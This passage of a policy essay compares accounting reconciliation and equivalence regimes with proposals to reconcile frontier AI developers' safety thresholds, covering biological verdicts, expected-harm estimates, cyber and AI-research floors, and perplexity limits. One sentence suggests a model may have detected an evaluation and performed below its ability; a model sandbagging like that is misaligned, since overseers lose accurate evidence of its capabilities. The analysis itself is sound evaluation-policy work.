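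The US figure quickly became the one people quoted. In April 1994, the Los Angeles Times' *Daimler-Benz Reports Worst Performance Since WWII* (1994) led with a loss of $1.08 billion and explained that it was calculated under American rules. The company wrote in its next annual report, *People are our future*, that leading analysts relied mainly on its US figures. It also switched to a more international layout for its income statement. Having to publish the differences seems to have given the company a reason to remove some of them.

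### Whether investors used the reconciliations

Researchers usually tested this by checking whether the adjustments helped explain a company's share price beyond what its results under its home rules explained. Amir, Harris and Venuti (1993) studied 101 companies from 20 countries between 1981 and 1991 in *A Comparison of the Value-Relevance of U.S. versus Non-U.S. GAAP Accounting Measures Using Form 20-F Reconciliations*. They found that the adjustments did help, especially those for goodwill and revalued property.

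This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a number can correlate with share prices even if no investor has read it. Rees and Elgers (1997), in *The Market's Valuation of Nonreported Accounting Measures*, studied companies registering with the SEC for the first time, which had to restate their results for earlier years as well. The adjustments for those years correlated with share prices at the time, even though nobody outside the companies had seen them yet. Investors had apparently learned much of the same information in other ways.

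Trading around the filing date gives more direct evidence of whether investors use reconciliations. In *Trading Volume Reaction to the Earnings Reconciliation from IAS to U.S. GAAP*, Chen and Sami (2008) studied companies that used the international standards and found that more shares changed hands around the filing when the adjustment to profit was larger. Some investors were probably reading the reconciliations, or at least trading on reports about them.

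By then the international and American rules had moved closer together. Henry, Lin and Yang examined 75 EU companies with American listings in *The European-U.S. "GAAP Gap"* (2009), using results from 2004 to 2006, just before the requirement ended. The gap between the two sets of results was shrinking, but most of the companies still reported more profit under IFRS than under US GAAP, with pensions and goodwill among the main reasons. The adjustments still helped to explain share prices, which suggests that investors were about to lose useful information.

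In *Does Eliminating the Form 20-F Reconciliation from IFRS to U.S. GAAP Have Capital Market Consequences?*, Kim, Li and Li (2012) found no evidence that eliminating the reconciliation made the companies' shares harder to trade, gave better-informed traders an advantage, or made analysts' forecasts worse. The companies also didn't start publishing the missing figures voluntarily.

These results can all be true. The adjustments contained information, but investors in large companies followed by many analysts could get enough of it elsewhere. The reassuring result is a poor guide for AI because an outsider who wants to know how a developer tested a model for biological risk has few other places to look.

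### Why the SEC dropped the requirement

The SEC proposed ending the reconciliation for foreign companies using IFRS in July 2007 and received about 125 letters. The SEC's *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (2008) records that investors disagreed. The investment bank Goldman Sachs, among others, found the reconciling figures not very useful for judging IFRS accounts, and the foreign companies Novartis and Nokia reported that analysts rarely asked about them. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, and the investment firm Maverick Capital gave examples of items they would never have known about from the IFRS accounts alone. Other opponents of the proposal valued the reconciliation as a check on quality because it led auditors to notice when a company had misapplied IFRS.

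The objectors also argued, reasonably, that the two boards would have less reason to keep working on their remaining differences if American regulators accepted IFRS as it was. The SEC answered that pressure from capital markets for common standards would continue with or without a reconciliation. That answer now looks too confident given how the joint projects ended, although that doesn't prove that the SEC's decision caused the slowdown.

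The SEC wrote that it cared more about whether the IASB had a sound process and whether investors could work with the results than about how closely the two rulebooks matched, and that no particular degree of convergence was necessary. By then around 7,000 companies in the EU had used IFRS for more than two years, and SEC staff had reviewed the accounts of over 100 foreign companies that used it. The agency also hoped that acceptance would persuade more companies to adopt IFRS and make it easier for them to raise money in America.

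Some critics wanted to keep the reconciliation until the IASB had more secure funding and better governance. The SEC thought it would be more effective to address those problems directly, and it was already planning a monitoring body for the IASB's parent with regulators from Europe and Japan. But this left the SEC relying on reforms that others had yet to finish, and its current chair has threatened to review the decision to drop the reconciliation, again over funding.

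The exemption came with conditions, and applied to financial years ending after 15 November 2007.

- The company had to use IFRS as the IASB issued it, and a national or regional version did not qualify.
- It had to state in its notes, "explicitly and unreservedly", that it complied with those standards.
- Its auditor had to give an unqualified opinion that it did.
- Companies using any other rules had to go on reconciling to US GAAP.

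The ban on regional versions mattered most in Europe, where the EU had carved out part of the international standard on financial instruments to give companies more freedom in accounting for hedges. Mondaq's *Countdown to the elimination of US GAAP reconciliation requirements for foreign private issuers* describes a compromise that let companies that had already filed accounts using this carve-out skip the US reconciliation for two years, provided they reconciled to the IASB's version instead. Many of the letter writers had asked for a permanent arrangement, but the SEC refused. It wanted a single version of IFRS, and a lasting exception would have given other jurisdictions less reason to avoid carve-outs of their own.

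### A reconciliation for three biological verdicts

In 2025, three developers published verdicts on whether their models had reached their own lower thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025), and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent in July (*ChatGPT agent System Card*, 2025). Both acted as a precaution, without having established that their model had reached the threshold. In November, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro was below the company's threshold (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). Newer models have since replaced all three, but the verdicts are still a good test of whether reconciliation could work for AI.

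The draft below uses the thresholds in force at the time to set out what could explain the different verdicts, besides how dangerous the models were. A reader who saw only the verdicts might conclude that Google's model was the least dangerous.

| Line | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | What public evidence cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published verdict | Treated as over | Treated as over | Below | |
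| Standard of proof | Could not rule out a crossing | No definitive evidence of a crossing | Threshold not reached | How likely each company thought a crossing was |
| Baseline | People with internet access only, in one main experiment | The tools of 2021 | No generative AI | Whether the control groups were equally capable |
| Actor | Someone with, for example, a science degree | A novice with basic relevant training | People with low to medium resources | How far the results would change with a different group |
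| Harm required | Obtaining or making a weapon and deploying it | Creating a known threat | Additional expected harm at severe scale | How much expected harm any of the models added |
| Model | | | | How the three models compare on the same tests |

The standard of proof could explain the whole difference. Suppose two companies each think there is a 30% chance that their model can do what the threshold describes. One counts a model as over the threshold unless that chance is below 10%, while the other does so only if it is above 50%. The first company will report that its model is over the threshold and the second will report that its model is not, even though the models are equally dangerous.

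It is easier to restate Anthropic's and OpenAI's verdicts under Google DeepMind's rule than to do the reverse. If Anthropic and OpenAI had called a model over the threshold only after establishing that it was, neither could have done so on the evidence they described, and their verdicts would no longer conflict with Google DeepMind's. To restate Google DeepMind's verdict under Anthropic's rule, a reader would have to know whether Google DeepMind could have ruled out a crossing to Anthropic's satisfaction. It found that Gemini 3 Pro gave accurate and occasionally usable information, but generally not complete enough to significantly help the actors Google DeepMind had chosen. That finding doesn't show how much doubt remained about a crossing.

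In one of Anthropic's experiments, people drew up plans relevant to biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. The baseline probably explains little here, because a control group without AI is close to both Google DeepMind's baseline and OpenAI's.

The actor line is harder to quantify. The three groups overlap, since a science graduate can also be a novice in the relevant techniques and have little money. A model might help such a person a great deal and an experienced technician hardly at all, or the reverse if only the technician knows enough to use its answers. Each company would have to publish separate results for people of different skill levels.

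On the harm line, only Google DeepMind's wording calls for an estimate of expected harm. Anterola and colleagues tried to build a common biological threshold from such estimates and concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a number. Google DeepMind's published reasoning was mainly about how complete the model's answers were, so in practice its test may have been closer to OpenAI's than the wording of the thresholds suggests.

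That leaves the model itself, the part most readers care about. Three models and three testing procedures make nine possible results, but only three are public, each from a developer testing its own model. Nobody can tell from those three how much the verdicts differ because of the models and how much because of the procedures. Outside testers could separate the two effects by running all nine combinations.

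Verdicts also can't be added up the way money can. Daimler-Benz's adjustments summed to the gap between its two results, but once one adjustment has changed a verdict from "over" to "below", the size of the remaining adjustments doesn't matter. Anthropic and OpenAI also published the same verdict for models that could have been quite different, much as Daimler-Benz's two totals matched in 1995. An AI reconciliation would be more useful if developers first restated the results behind the verdict, such as test scores for a given group of people against a given baseline, and then applied each company's decision rule.

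Developers would have to do most of the restating themselves, because outsiders can't see most of their biological testing, just as outsiders could not have calculated Daimler-Benz's hidden reserves. Some details would have to stay confidential, so a trusted tester might have to check them in place of the public. The SEC could demand the figures because Daimler-Benz wanted access to American investors. No regulator has yet made market access depend on restating an AI verdict under someone else's threshold.

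A common reference rulebook would also keep the number of statements manageable. METR surveyed twelve developers' policies. If each developer had to restate a result under the other eleven policies, they would produce 132 statements, but with one reference rulebook they would need only twelve. The SEC used US GAAP as its reference simply because it was the American standard, and AI has no obvious candidate.

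### Crosswalks between AI frameworks

AI governance so far has crosswalks, which are tables that match the clauses of one framework with those of another. In October 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published one. It covers NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and managing risks, and AI Verify, a Singaporean framework with process checks and software tests. A company can look up a NIST clause and find the AI Verify checks on the same subject. NIST has also worked with Japan on a crosswalk to Japanese guidance.

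Matching the clauses of two countries' frameworks saves work for a company that operates in both, since it can reuse its documents. It can also show that one framework leaves out a subject that the other covers. But a match means only that both frameworks deal with the same subject. A system that satisfies one may still fail the other, and two companies following the same clause may reach different results. One NIST clause, for example, calls on organizations to determine and document how much risk they will tolerate, so two developers could both comply even if one tolerated a thousand times as much risk as the other.

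A crosswalk between the German and American rules of 1993 would have had the same weakness. It would have listed the two rules on provisions for losses as a match because they covered the same subject, even though the difference between them changed Daimler-Benz's figures by more than DM 4 billion.

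## A common unit of measurement: expected harm, capability indices and rates of progress

AI frameworks have no common unit like money in accounting, so crosswalks can't convert results between them. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues tried to supply one. They measure the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons as expected harm, and the danger of automated AI research by how fast models improve. They propose a common floor for cyberattacks and another for AI research, but conclude that nobody yet has the evidence to set one for biological weapons.

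### Expected harm in dollars

Koessler and colleagues had already recommended expected harm as the unit for misuse in 2024, and Murray and colleagues worked out a procedure for estimating it in 2025. Following them, Anterola and colleagues divide misuse into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware, and calculate the yearly harm from each one:

expected harm = N × P × h

- N is the number of attacks that people attempt in a year.
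- P is the probability that an attempt succeeds.
- h is the harm from one success, in dollars for cyberattacks and in casualties for biological weapons.

They make this calculation for a world without AI and again for a world with the model, and the difference is the harm the model adds. They then multiply that harm by s, which represents how widely the developer releases the model. The value of s is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public API (an online connection for other people's software).

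Take ransomware attacks on large companies. Without AI, the paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, at a cost of $4 million each:

50,000 × 0.50 × $4 million = $100 billion

It then assumes that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts, and that 60% of the extra ones would succeed:

5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

Total harm rises from $100 billion to $112 billion, so the model adds $12 billion. This assumes the original attackers get no help from it. If they used the model too, and also succeeded 60% of the time, total harm would be $132 billion and the model would have added $32 billion.

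The authors repeat the calculation for ten pathways and for several ways of releasing the model.

| Release | s for ransomware against large companies | Harm added by that pathway | Harm added by all ten pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $24 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $12 billion | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion |
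| Access for vetted customers | 0.009 | $108 million | $320 million |
| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 | Under $10 million |

The paper compares its harm estimate with $1 billion, the property-damage figure in California's SB 53. Its estimate for public access is $67.9 billion, so a developer would have to cut people's exposure to the model to about 1.5% of the public-access level to get below $1 billion. But the law's figure refers to a single incident, while the paper adds up harm over a whole year. The largest pathway in the estimate is 1.92 million extra account takeovers at $10,000 each, which is a lot of crime but not what most people mean by a catastrophe. The paper acknowledges the mismatch and treats the $1 billion as a rough reference.

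### Where the numbers come from

Most of the inputs are the authors' own guesses, and they label them as such.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cybercrime damage without AI | $500 billion | A published estimate with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| How that damage divides among the ten pathways | $100 billion for ransomware against large companies, for example | The authors' guess, adjusted so that the pathways add up to $500 billion |
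| Extra attempts because of AI | 2% to 20%, depending on the pathway | The authors' guess |
| Success rate of extra ransomware and data-theft attacks on large companies | 60% | Mythos Preview's results in a simulated attack |
| Success rate of other extra attempts | 0.1% to 30% | The authors' guess |
| Values of s | About 0 to 2 | The authors' guess |
| Help that AI gives to defenders | None | A simplification |

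Even the 60% is uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper estimates the same quantity at 8.4% by multiplying the chances of getting through each phase of an attack. The paper doesn't resolve this disagreement, and using the lower figure would reduce the $12 billion in the example to about $1.7 billion.

A bigger weakness is that the total hardly depends on how well a model does in the simulated attack. Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten runs and has a total of $67.9 billion. GPT-5.5 finished it twice and has a total of $55.9 billion. A model that never finished it would still have a total of $49.9 billion. Nearly all of that comes from phishing, email fraud and other low-skill crime, for which the authors chose every number themselves. By the $1 billion reference, all three models would be too dangerous for public access. The calculation may help a developer compare ways of releasing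 one model, but it doesn't help much in deciding which models need stronger safeguards.

It also does not fully translate one company's threshold into another's. Google DeepMind's threshold requires additional expected harm "at severe scale", and the company would have to define that scale in dollars before anyone could compare the threshold directly with OpenAI's.

### The cyber floor

The proposed floor for cyberattacks is based on the 32-step simulated attack, not the dollar figures. A model reaches it by completing the attack from start to finish at least once. Testers would have to fix the number of runs in advance, use the same supporting software for every model, and give each model a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

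The token budget matters because models perform better when they can work for longer. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. A developer could therefore keep a model's score below the threshold by running short tests. Fixing the budget prevents this, but testers may still miss what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

Anterola and colleagues chose "more than zero" because no model released before 2026 had completed the attack, and because any other threshold, such as 5%, would need its own justification. To avoid a verdict that depends on one lucky run, they calculate a confidence interval for the success rate with the standard Clopper–Pearson method and require its lower end to be above zero.

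This doesn't work, because under that method a single success always puts the lower end of the interval above zero. With one success in ten runs, the 95% interval starts at about 0.25%. The rule is therefore the same as "at least one success", and the verdict depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of reaching the floor in ten runs and a 92% chance in fifty. Fixing the number of runs in advance would make the test equal for everyone, but the paper doesn't specify a number.

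If the floor had existed in April 2026, both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have reached it, and Anthropic would have needed stronger safeguards even though its main policy had no cyber threshold. But the floor would take effect fairly late. OpenAI was already treating a model as High for cybersecurity in February, when the new models in the paper's results were still failing to complete the attack in every run.

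The paper also sketches higher floors, for models that find unknown flaws on their own and for models that break into well-defended targets. These floors now matter more for the most capable models. It suggests a test for finding and exploiting flaws but gives no score that a model would have to reach.

Outsiders could run the simulated attack themselves, which is an improvement on the wording "removes existing bottlenecks". But they couldn't check a developer's claims about who has access to a model without seeing how well the developer vets customers and catches misuse. No current law would punish a developer for ignoring the floor, since SB 53 only penalizes a company for breaking its own framework.

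### Why there is no biological floor yet

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological weapons but don't put numbers in it. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no record for estimating how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they would hurt. Experts can give their best judgments but, unlike with cybercrime, nobody can check those judgments against past attacks.

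The paper instead concentrates on P, the chance that an attempt succeeds. It splits an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies the chances of getting through each one. With made-up numbers for four of the stages, someone might have a 50% chance of planning the attack properly, 2% of getting the materials, 5% of preparing them and 10% of delivering them, which gives one chance in 20,000. Even if an AI made the planning perfect, the chance would rise only to one in 10,000, because the other stages would be just as hard.

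That is reassuring only if the other stages stay hard. An attacker may have several ways of getting materials, and two independent ways with a 2% chance of success each give a combined chance of almost 4%. Laboratory automation and AI design tools may also make the practical stages easier. These barriers still seem to hold, but they seem to be weakening.

A floor would also need a test that models haven't already maxed out, that several developers accept, and that covers an attack from start to finish. The simulated cyberattack comes close to meeting all three requirements and none of the biological tests does, but no outside group has yet replicated the cyberattack results.

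| Test | Room for models to improve | Accepted by more than one developer | Covers the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | No | Yes | No, mainly planning |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes, with leading models at about 52% and experts at 22% | Yes | No, mainly practical knowledge |
| Anthropic's trials with experts | Yes | No | Nearly, but only in the laboratory |

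Anthropic's trials measure how much better people do with a model than without one. The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just below the 2 that Anthropic had set as its warning sign. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The apparent drop may be noise, because the trials were small, or Opus 4.6 may have detected the test and performed below its ability.

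The paper does describe a possible floor for use once experts have estimated AI's effect on each stage. A computer would draw thousands of combinations of values from the experts' ranges, and the floor would be reached if, for example, the overall chance of success doubled in at least a tenth of them. The increase would have to come from the hard practical stages, since models are already good at planning. Even this floor would be far higher than California's threshold of just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, because it concerns mass-casualty attacks.

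### Capability indices and time horizons

Nobody can sensibly put a dollar figure on the harm from automated AI research, because it has never happened before. The paper therefore measures how quickly models are improving, which requires a scale that stays useful for years. Most benchmarks don't stay useful that long, because models soon get nearly everything right.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Epoch can then compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. When models reach the top scores on old benchmarks, Epoch can add harder ones.

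The result is a bit like an IQ score, as *General capability and capabilities generally* points out. IQ scores rank people, but the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same size as the step from 85 to 100. Unequal steps hardly matter for ranking models, but a rule about how fast models improve needs equal steps. If a point at the top of the index took half as much real improvement as a point lower down, a model that seemed to be improving at four times the old rate would be improving at only twice that rate.

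The choice of benchmarks also affects the measured rate of progress. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress on most measures speeds up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, shows no acceleration. Epoch suggests that this may be because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training.

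METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers behind the measure, gives Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, they have doubled about every three and a half months among more recent models, or grown roughly tenfold in a year.

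The tasks are mostly software work, so a time horizon is weak evidence of other abilities, such as laboratory skills. METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. By May 2026, Anterola and colleagues considered the measure close to saturation, so they preferred the ECI. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

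### Five times the trend

The proposed floor for AI research fires when a company's models improve at least five times as fast as its past trend for at least three months. Testers would apply it in three steps:

1. Fit a trend to the company's ECI scores over a fixed past period. Its slope, r₀, is the normal number of points gained per year.
2. Compare the newest model with the company's latest leading model that is at least three months older. Divide the gain in points by the time between them, which gives r.
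3. Divide r by r₀. The floor fires if the answer is 5 or more.

The past period has to stay fixed. If it moved forward every year, a company that kept accelerating would keep raising its own baseline and might never reach the floor.

The authors try the rule on Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only two months earlier, so they go back to Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and appeared 134 days before Mythos Preview:

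r = (161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 = 43.58 points a year

For the trend they use two older models, released 357 days apart, with scores of 122 and 138:

r₀ = (138 − 122) ÷ 357 × 365 = 16.36 points a year

Dividing 43.58 by 16.36 gives 2.66, so Anthropic was improving at 2.66 times its earlier rate, which is well below the floor. Mythos Preview scored 161 and would have needed about 175 to reach the floor. The scores are readings from a chart, so the result isn't exact, but no plausible misreading would account for a gap that large.

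The date is easier to get wrong. The paper uses the public release date because companies don't always say when a model was ready for internal use. Suppose a model gains 31 points in 134 days, which is 5.2 times the trend and reaches the floor. If the company keeps it in-house for another 30 days, the figure falls to 4.2 and the model passes, even though the company's researchers have been using it the whole time. The paper suggests that outside audits might be necessary to prevent this.

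Measuring each company against its own trend can also treat companies differently when they are progressing at the same speed. If two companies both gain 60 points a year, but one used to gain 10 and the other 20, the first is at six times its trend and the second at three, so only the first reaches the floor. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's thread still active in late 2026, finds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled during 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. A baseline that includes OpenAI's faster period would make the floor harder for OpenAI to reach.

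### A doubling that never counts

OpenAI's threshold concerns progress at five times the normal rate for "several months", while Anthropic's concerns a doubling of the rate over a year. Anterola and colleagues argue that the two are equivalent if "several months" means three. Their arithmetic is right, because with a normal trend of 16.36 points a year, both thresholds imply 16.36 points of extra progress.

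| | Twice the trend for a year | Five times the trend for three months |
|---|---|---|
| Normal progress over that time | 16.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Actual progress | 32.7 points | 20.5 points |
| Extra progress | 16.4 points | 16.4 points |
| Does the five-times floor fire? | No | Yes |

In both cases the company ends up one year ahead of schedule. The same is true if progress is exponential. Doubling the rate for a year multiplies capability by an extra factor of e^(r₀), and so does progressing at five times the normal rate for a quarter of a year.

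But the floor measures speed, not extra progress. A company that doubles its rate and keeps it there always has a ratio of 2, so it never triggers the floor. After five years, it would still be below the floor but five years ahead of its old trend. A company that moves at five times the trend for three months and then returns to normal averages exactly twice the trend over the year, so it would also meet the speed part of Anthropic's threshold. The five-times rule therefore catches only some of the accelerations that a doubling rule would catch, which makes it the weaker common floor.

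This has probably already mattered. METR examined AI's effect on research at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. A doubling caused by AI is close to what Anthropic's own threshold describes, but even a threefold increase is well short of a fivefold one.

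The estimate is hard for outsiders to check. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. nostalgebraist also doubts the explanation and suggests that Anthropic may simply have been late to adopt the large-scale training of reasoning models that sped up OpenAI in 2024. If so, the acceleration is real, but automated AI researchers aren't its main cause. Anterola and colleagues would still let the floor trigger in such a case, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare for other dangers, whatever its cause.

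One fix would be to count the extra progress directly and trigger the floor once a company is a year ahead of its trend. That would treat a long period of doubled progress and a short burst alike, but the result would depend heavily on the starting point. Counting from Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview was 10 points, or about seven months, ahead of the trend. But Opus 4.5 was about 5 points below a line drawn through the two older models, and Mythos Preview was only about 5 points, or less than four months, ahead of that line.

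### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models using a different unit, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen (Pachocki, 2026). Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69.

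The main proposal quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, is for developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross one until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be.

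That uncertainty is part of the argument for the proposal. A limit on perplexity could stop a model with abilities nobody had tested for, whereas a capability threshold covers only the dangers somebody thought to describe. A perplexity limit also accounts for better algorithms, which a compute threshold does not. And perplexity has no maximum score that models could reach within a year or two, although no model can predict text perfectly.

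Perplexity's main weakness is that developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. It therefore doesn't reflect what the model gains from the reinforcement learning that follows, which rewards the model for solving problems. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes OpenAI figures that show little change in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although few people who used both would call them similar.

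Anthropic's chief science officer made the same objection in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's in return, but argued that perplexity alone would make a poor limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his examples, which use Anthropic's internal capability scores, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

| Pair of OpenAI models | Perplexity | Capability score |
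|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Nearly the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower, and so better, for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He modeled the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, newer models still gained 6.9 points a year, 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. If the same holds elsewhere, a cap could slow progress by about half at most. He isn't sure that it does, since companies under a cap would put more effort into everything the cap doesn't limit.

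Kaplan expects companies to respond to a limit meant to allow more time for safety work by shifting toward reinforcement learning, and he thinks this could be dangerous. According to 凤凰网, he argues that reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of teaching models to behave in unintended ways, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Companies could also make their models' perplexity look worse on purpose. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. Kaplan thinks that subtler changes to training could have a similar effect with almost no downside.

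Comparing different companies' models is difficult even when the companies are honest, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of the token probabilities add up to 100 for each. One model splits the passage into 100 tokens and averages 1.00 per token, while the other splits it into 125 and averages 0.80. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would seem closer to any limit than they are.

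*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* offers a fairly simple solution to this problem. It multiplies each model's average by that model's token count to recover the total, then divides by a common number. In the example, both models would get 1.00. The companies would still have to use the same text, and OpenAI measured its models on part of its own code, which outsiders don't have. A public test text would solve that but could end up in the next model's training data.

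Perplexity also mixes accuracy with confidence. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate model doesn't always have the lower perplexity. For example, on two questions with two possible answers each, model A might give the right answer a probability of 51% both times, while model B gives it 99% on the first question and 45% on the second. Model A rates the right answer as more likely on both questions and model B on only one, yet model B has the lower log-perplexity, at 0.40 against 0.67.

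OpenAI's figures also show how much the choice of unit can affect a rule based on the rate of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. That increase would have triggered a five-times rule based on log-perplexity. But the earlier rate was so low partly because OpenAI was making most of its progress through reinforcement learning. During 2024, when its ECI scores began rising twice as fast, its models' log-perplexity barely changed.

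The sudden change may also be partly an artifact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges it used a small amount of test text, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. He still considers perplexity worth publishing. He thinks the trend within each company matters most for now, so companies needn't wait until their scores are comparable.

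Kaplan would track perplexity, a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. An index like the ECI could measure overall capability, provided the companies agreed on which benchmarks to include. Anthropic's version uses a different set of benchmarks from Epoch's, so a score of 161 on one doesn't indicate the same capability as 161 on the other.

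## Equivalence decisions: accepting another jurisdiction's rules

Regulators can accept each other's rules without a common unit of measurement. The SEC did so in 2007, when it stopped requiring foreign companies that used IFRS to reconcile their accounts to US rules. The EU faced the reverse question of whether American, Japanese and other foreign companies could use their home accounting rules on European markets. Its process was more formal, with a legal test, technical advice and deadlines, so it is easier to see what each decision depended on.

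### The investor test

EU law required foreign companies with securities on EU markets to report under IFRS or equivalent rules. The requirement was due to start in January 2007, but the European Commission postponed it by two years to give other countries more time to converge.

Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1569/2007* (2007) allows foreign rules to count as equivalent if investors could assess a company's finances and prospects much as they would under IFRS, and so "are likely to make the same decisions" about buying, keeping or selling its securities. The profit figures don't have to match. If a carmaker reports a profit of €90 million under US GAAP and would have reported €100 million under IFRS, the rules can still pass, provided investors understand the difference and would pay about the same for the shares.

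Two other parts of the regulation have little to do with investors. One required reciprocity, so the Commission could accept a country's rules only if that country let EU companies use IFRS. The other, Article 4, let the Commission accept rules temporarily, until the end of 2011 at the latest. A country could qualify by publicly promising before July 2008 to converge with or adopt IFRS by the end of 2011, and then working toward that goal.

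In April 2007, eight months before the Commission adopted the test, EU leaders and the American president had already agreed to work toward accepting each other's accounting rules by 2009 or sooner.

### The 2005 list of differences

The Commission took its technical advice from the Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR), a group of national regulators. In 2004 the Commission asked CESR to compare American, Canadian and Japanese rules with IFRS, and told it to ignore any projects to bring them closer together.

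CESR's *Technical Advice on Equivalence of Certain Third Country GAAP* (2005) found all three rulebooks equivalent as a whole, as long as companies provided extra information about a list of significant differences. CESR proposed one of three remedies for each difference.

| Remedy | What the company would add | Example for an American company |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure A | An explanation of how it had treated an item, including its assumptions | Pensions and other employee benefits |
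| Disclosure B | The effect of the IFRS treatment on profit or equity, before and after tax | Development costs |
| Supplementary statement | Condensed accounts, redone to follow one IFRS requirement | Certain special-purpose companies that US GAAP left out of a group's accounts |

Under Disclosure B, an American carmaker that had treated €10 million of engine development as an immediate cost would have to report that its pre-tax profit would have been €10 million higher under IFRS. This would be one line of a full reconciliation, which CESR advised against requiring because academic research suggested that markets usually price in accounting differences once companies disclose them. Each company would decide which items on the list were material to its own accounts, and an auditor would check the result.

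CESR called its approach outcome-based, but it mostly compared the texts of the standards and asked practitioners which differences mattered. It didn't test whether investors would make the same decisions when given two versions of the same accounts. It also relied on each country's authorities to report how they enforced the rules, and didn't check what they said. CESR was open about this, and warned that the standards alone could not establish equivalence if auditing or enforcement was weak.

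### From differences to promises

By the end of 2007, CESR had changed its method. The Commission had asked how far the American and Japanese boards had dealt with the 2005 list. CESR (2007) updated its tables of differences, but argued in a December consultation paper that the tables were no longer a good basis for a decision.

Some of its reasons were sound. The boards were rewriting so many standards that any comparison would soon be out of date, and the importance of a difference depends on the company. There were also practical reasons. Some companies and investors argued that once the EU had accepted a set of accounting standards, regulators had no legal power to demand extra disclosures from the companies using it. Audit firms also doubted that they could vouch for figures that fell outside a company's own accounting rules. The remedies that had justified the favorable verdict in 2005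 were therefore dropped.

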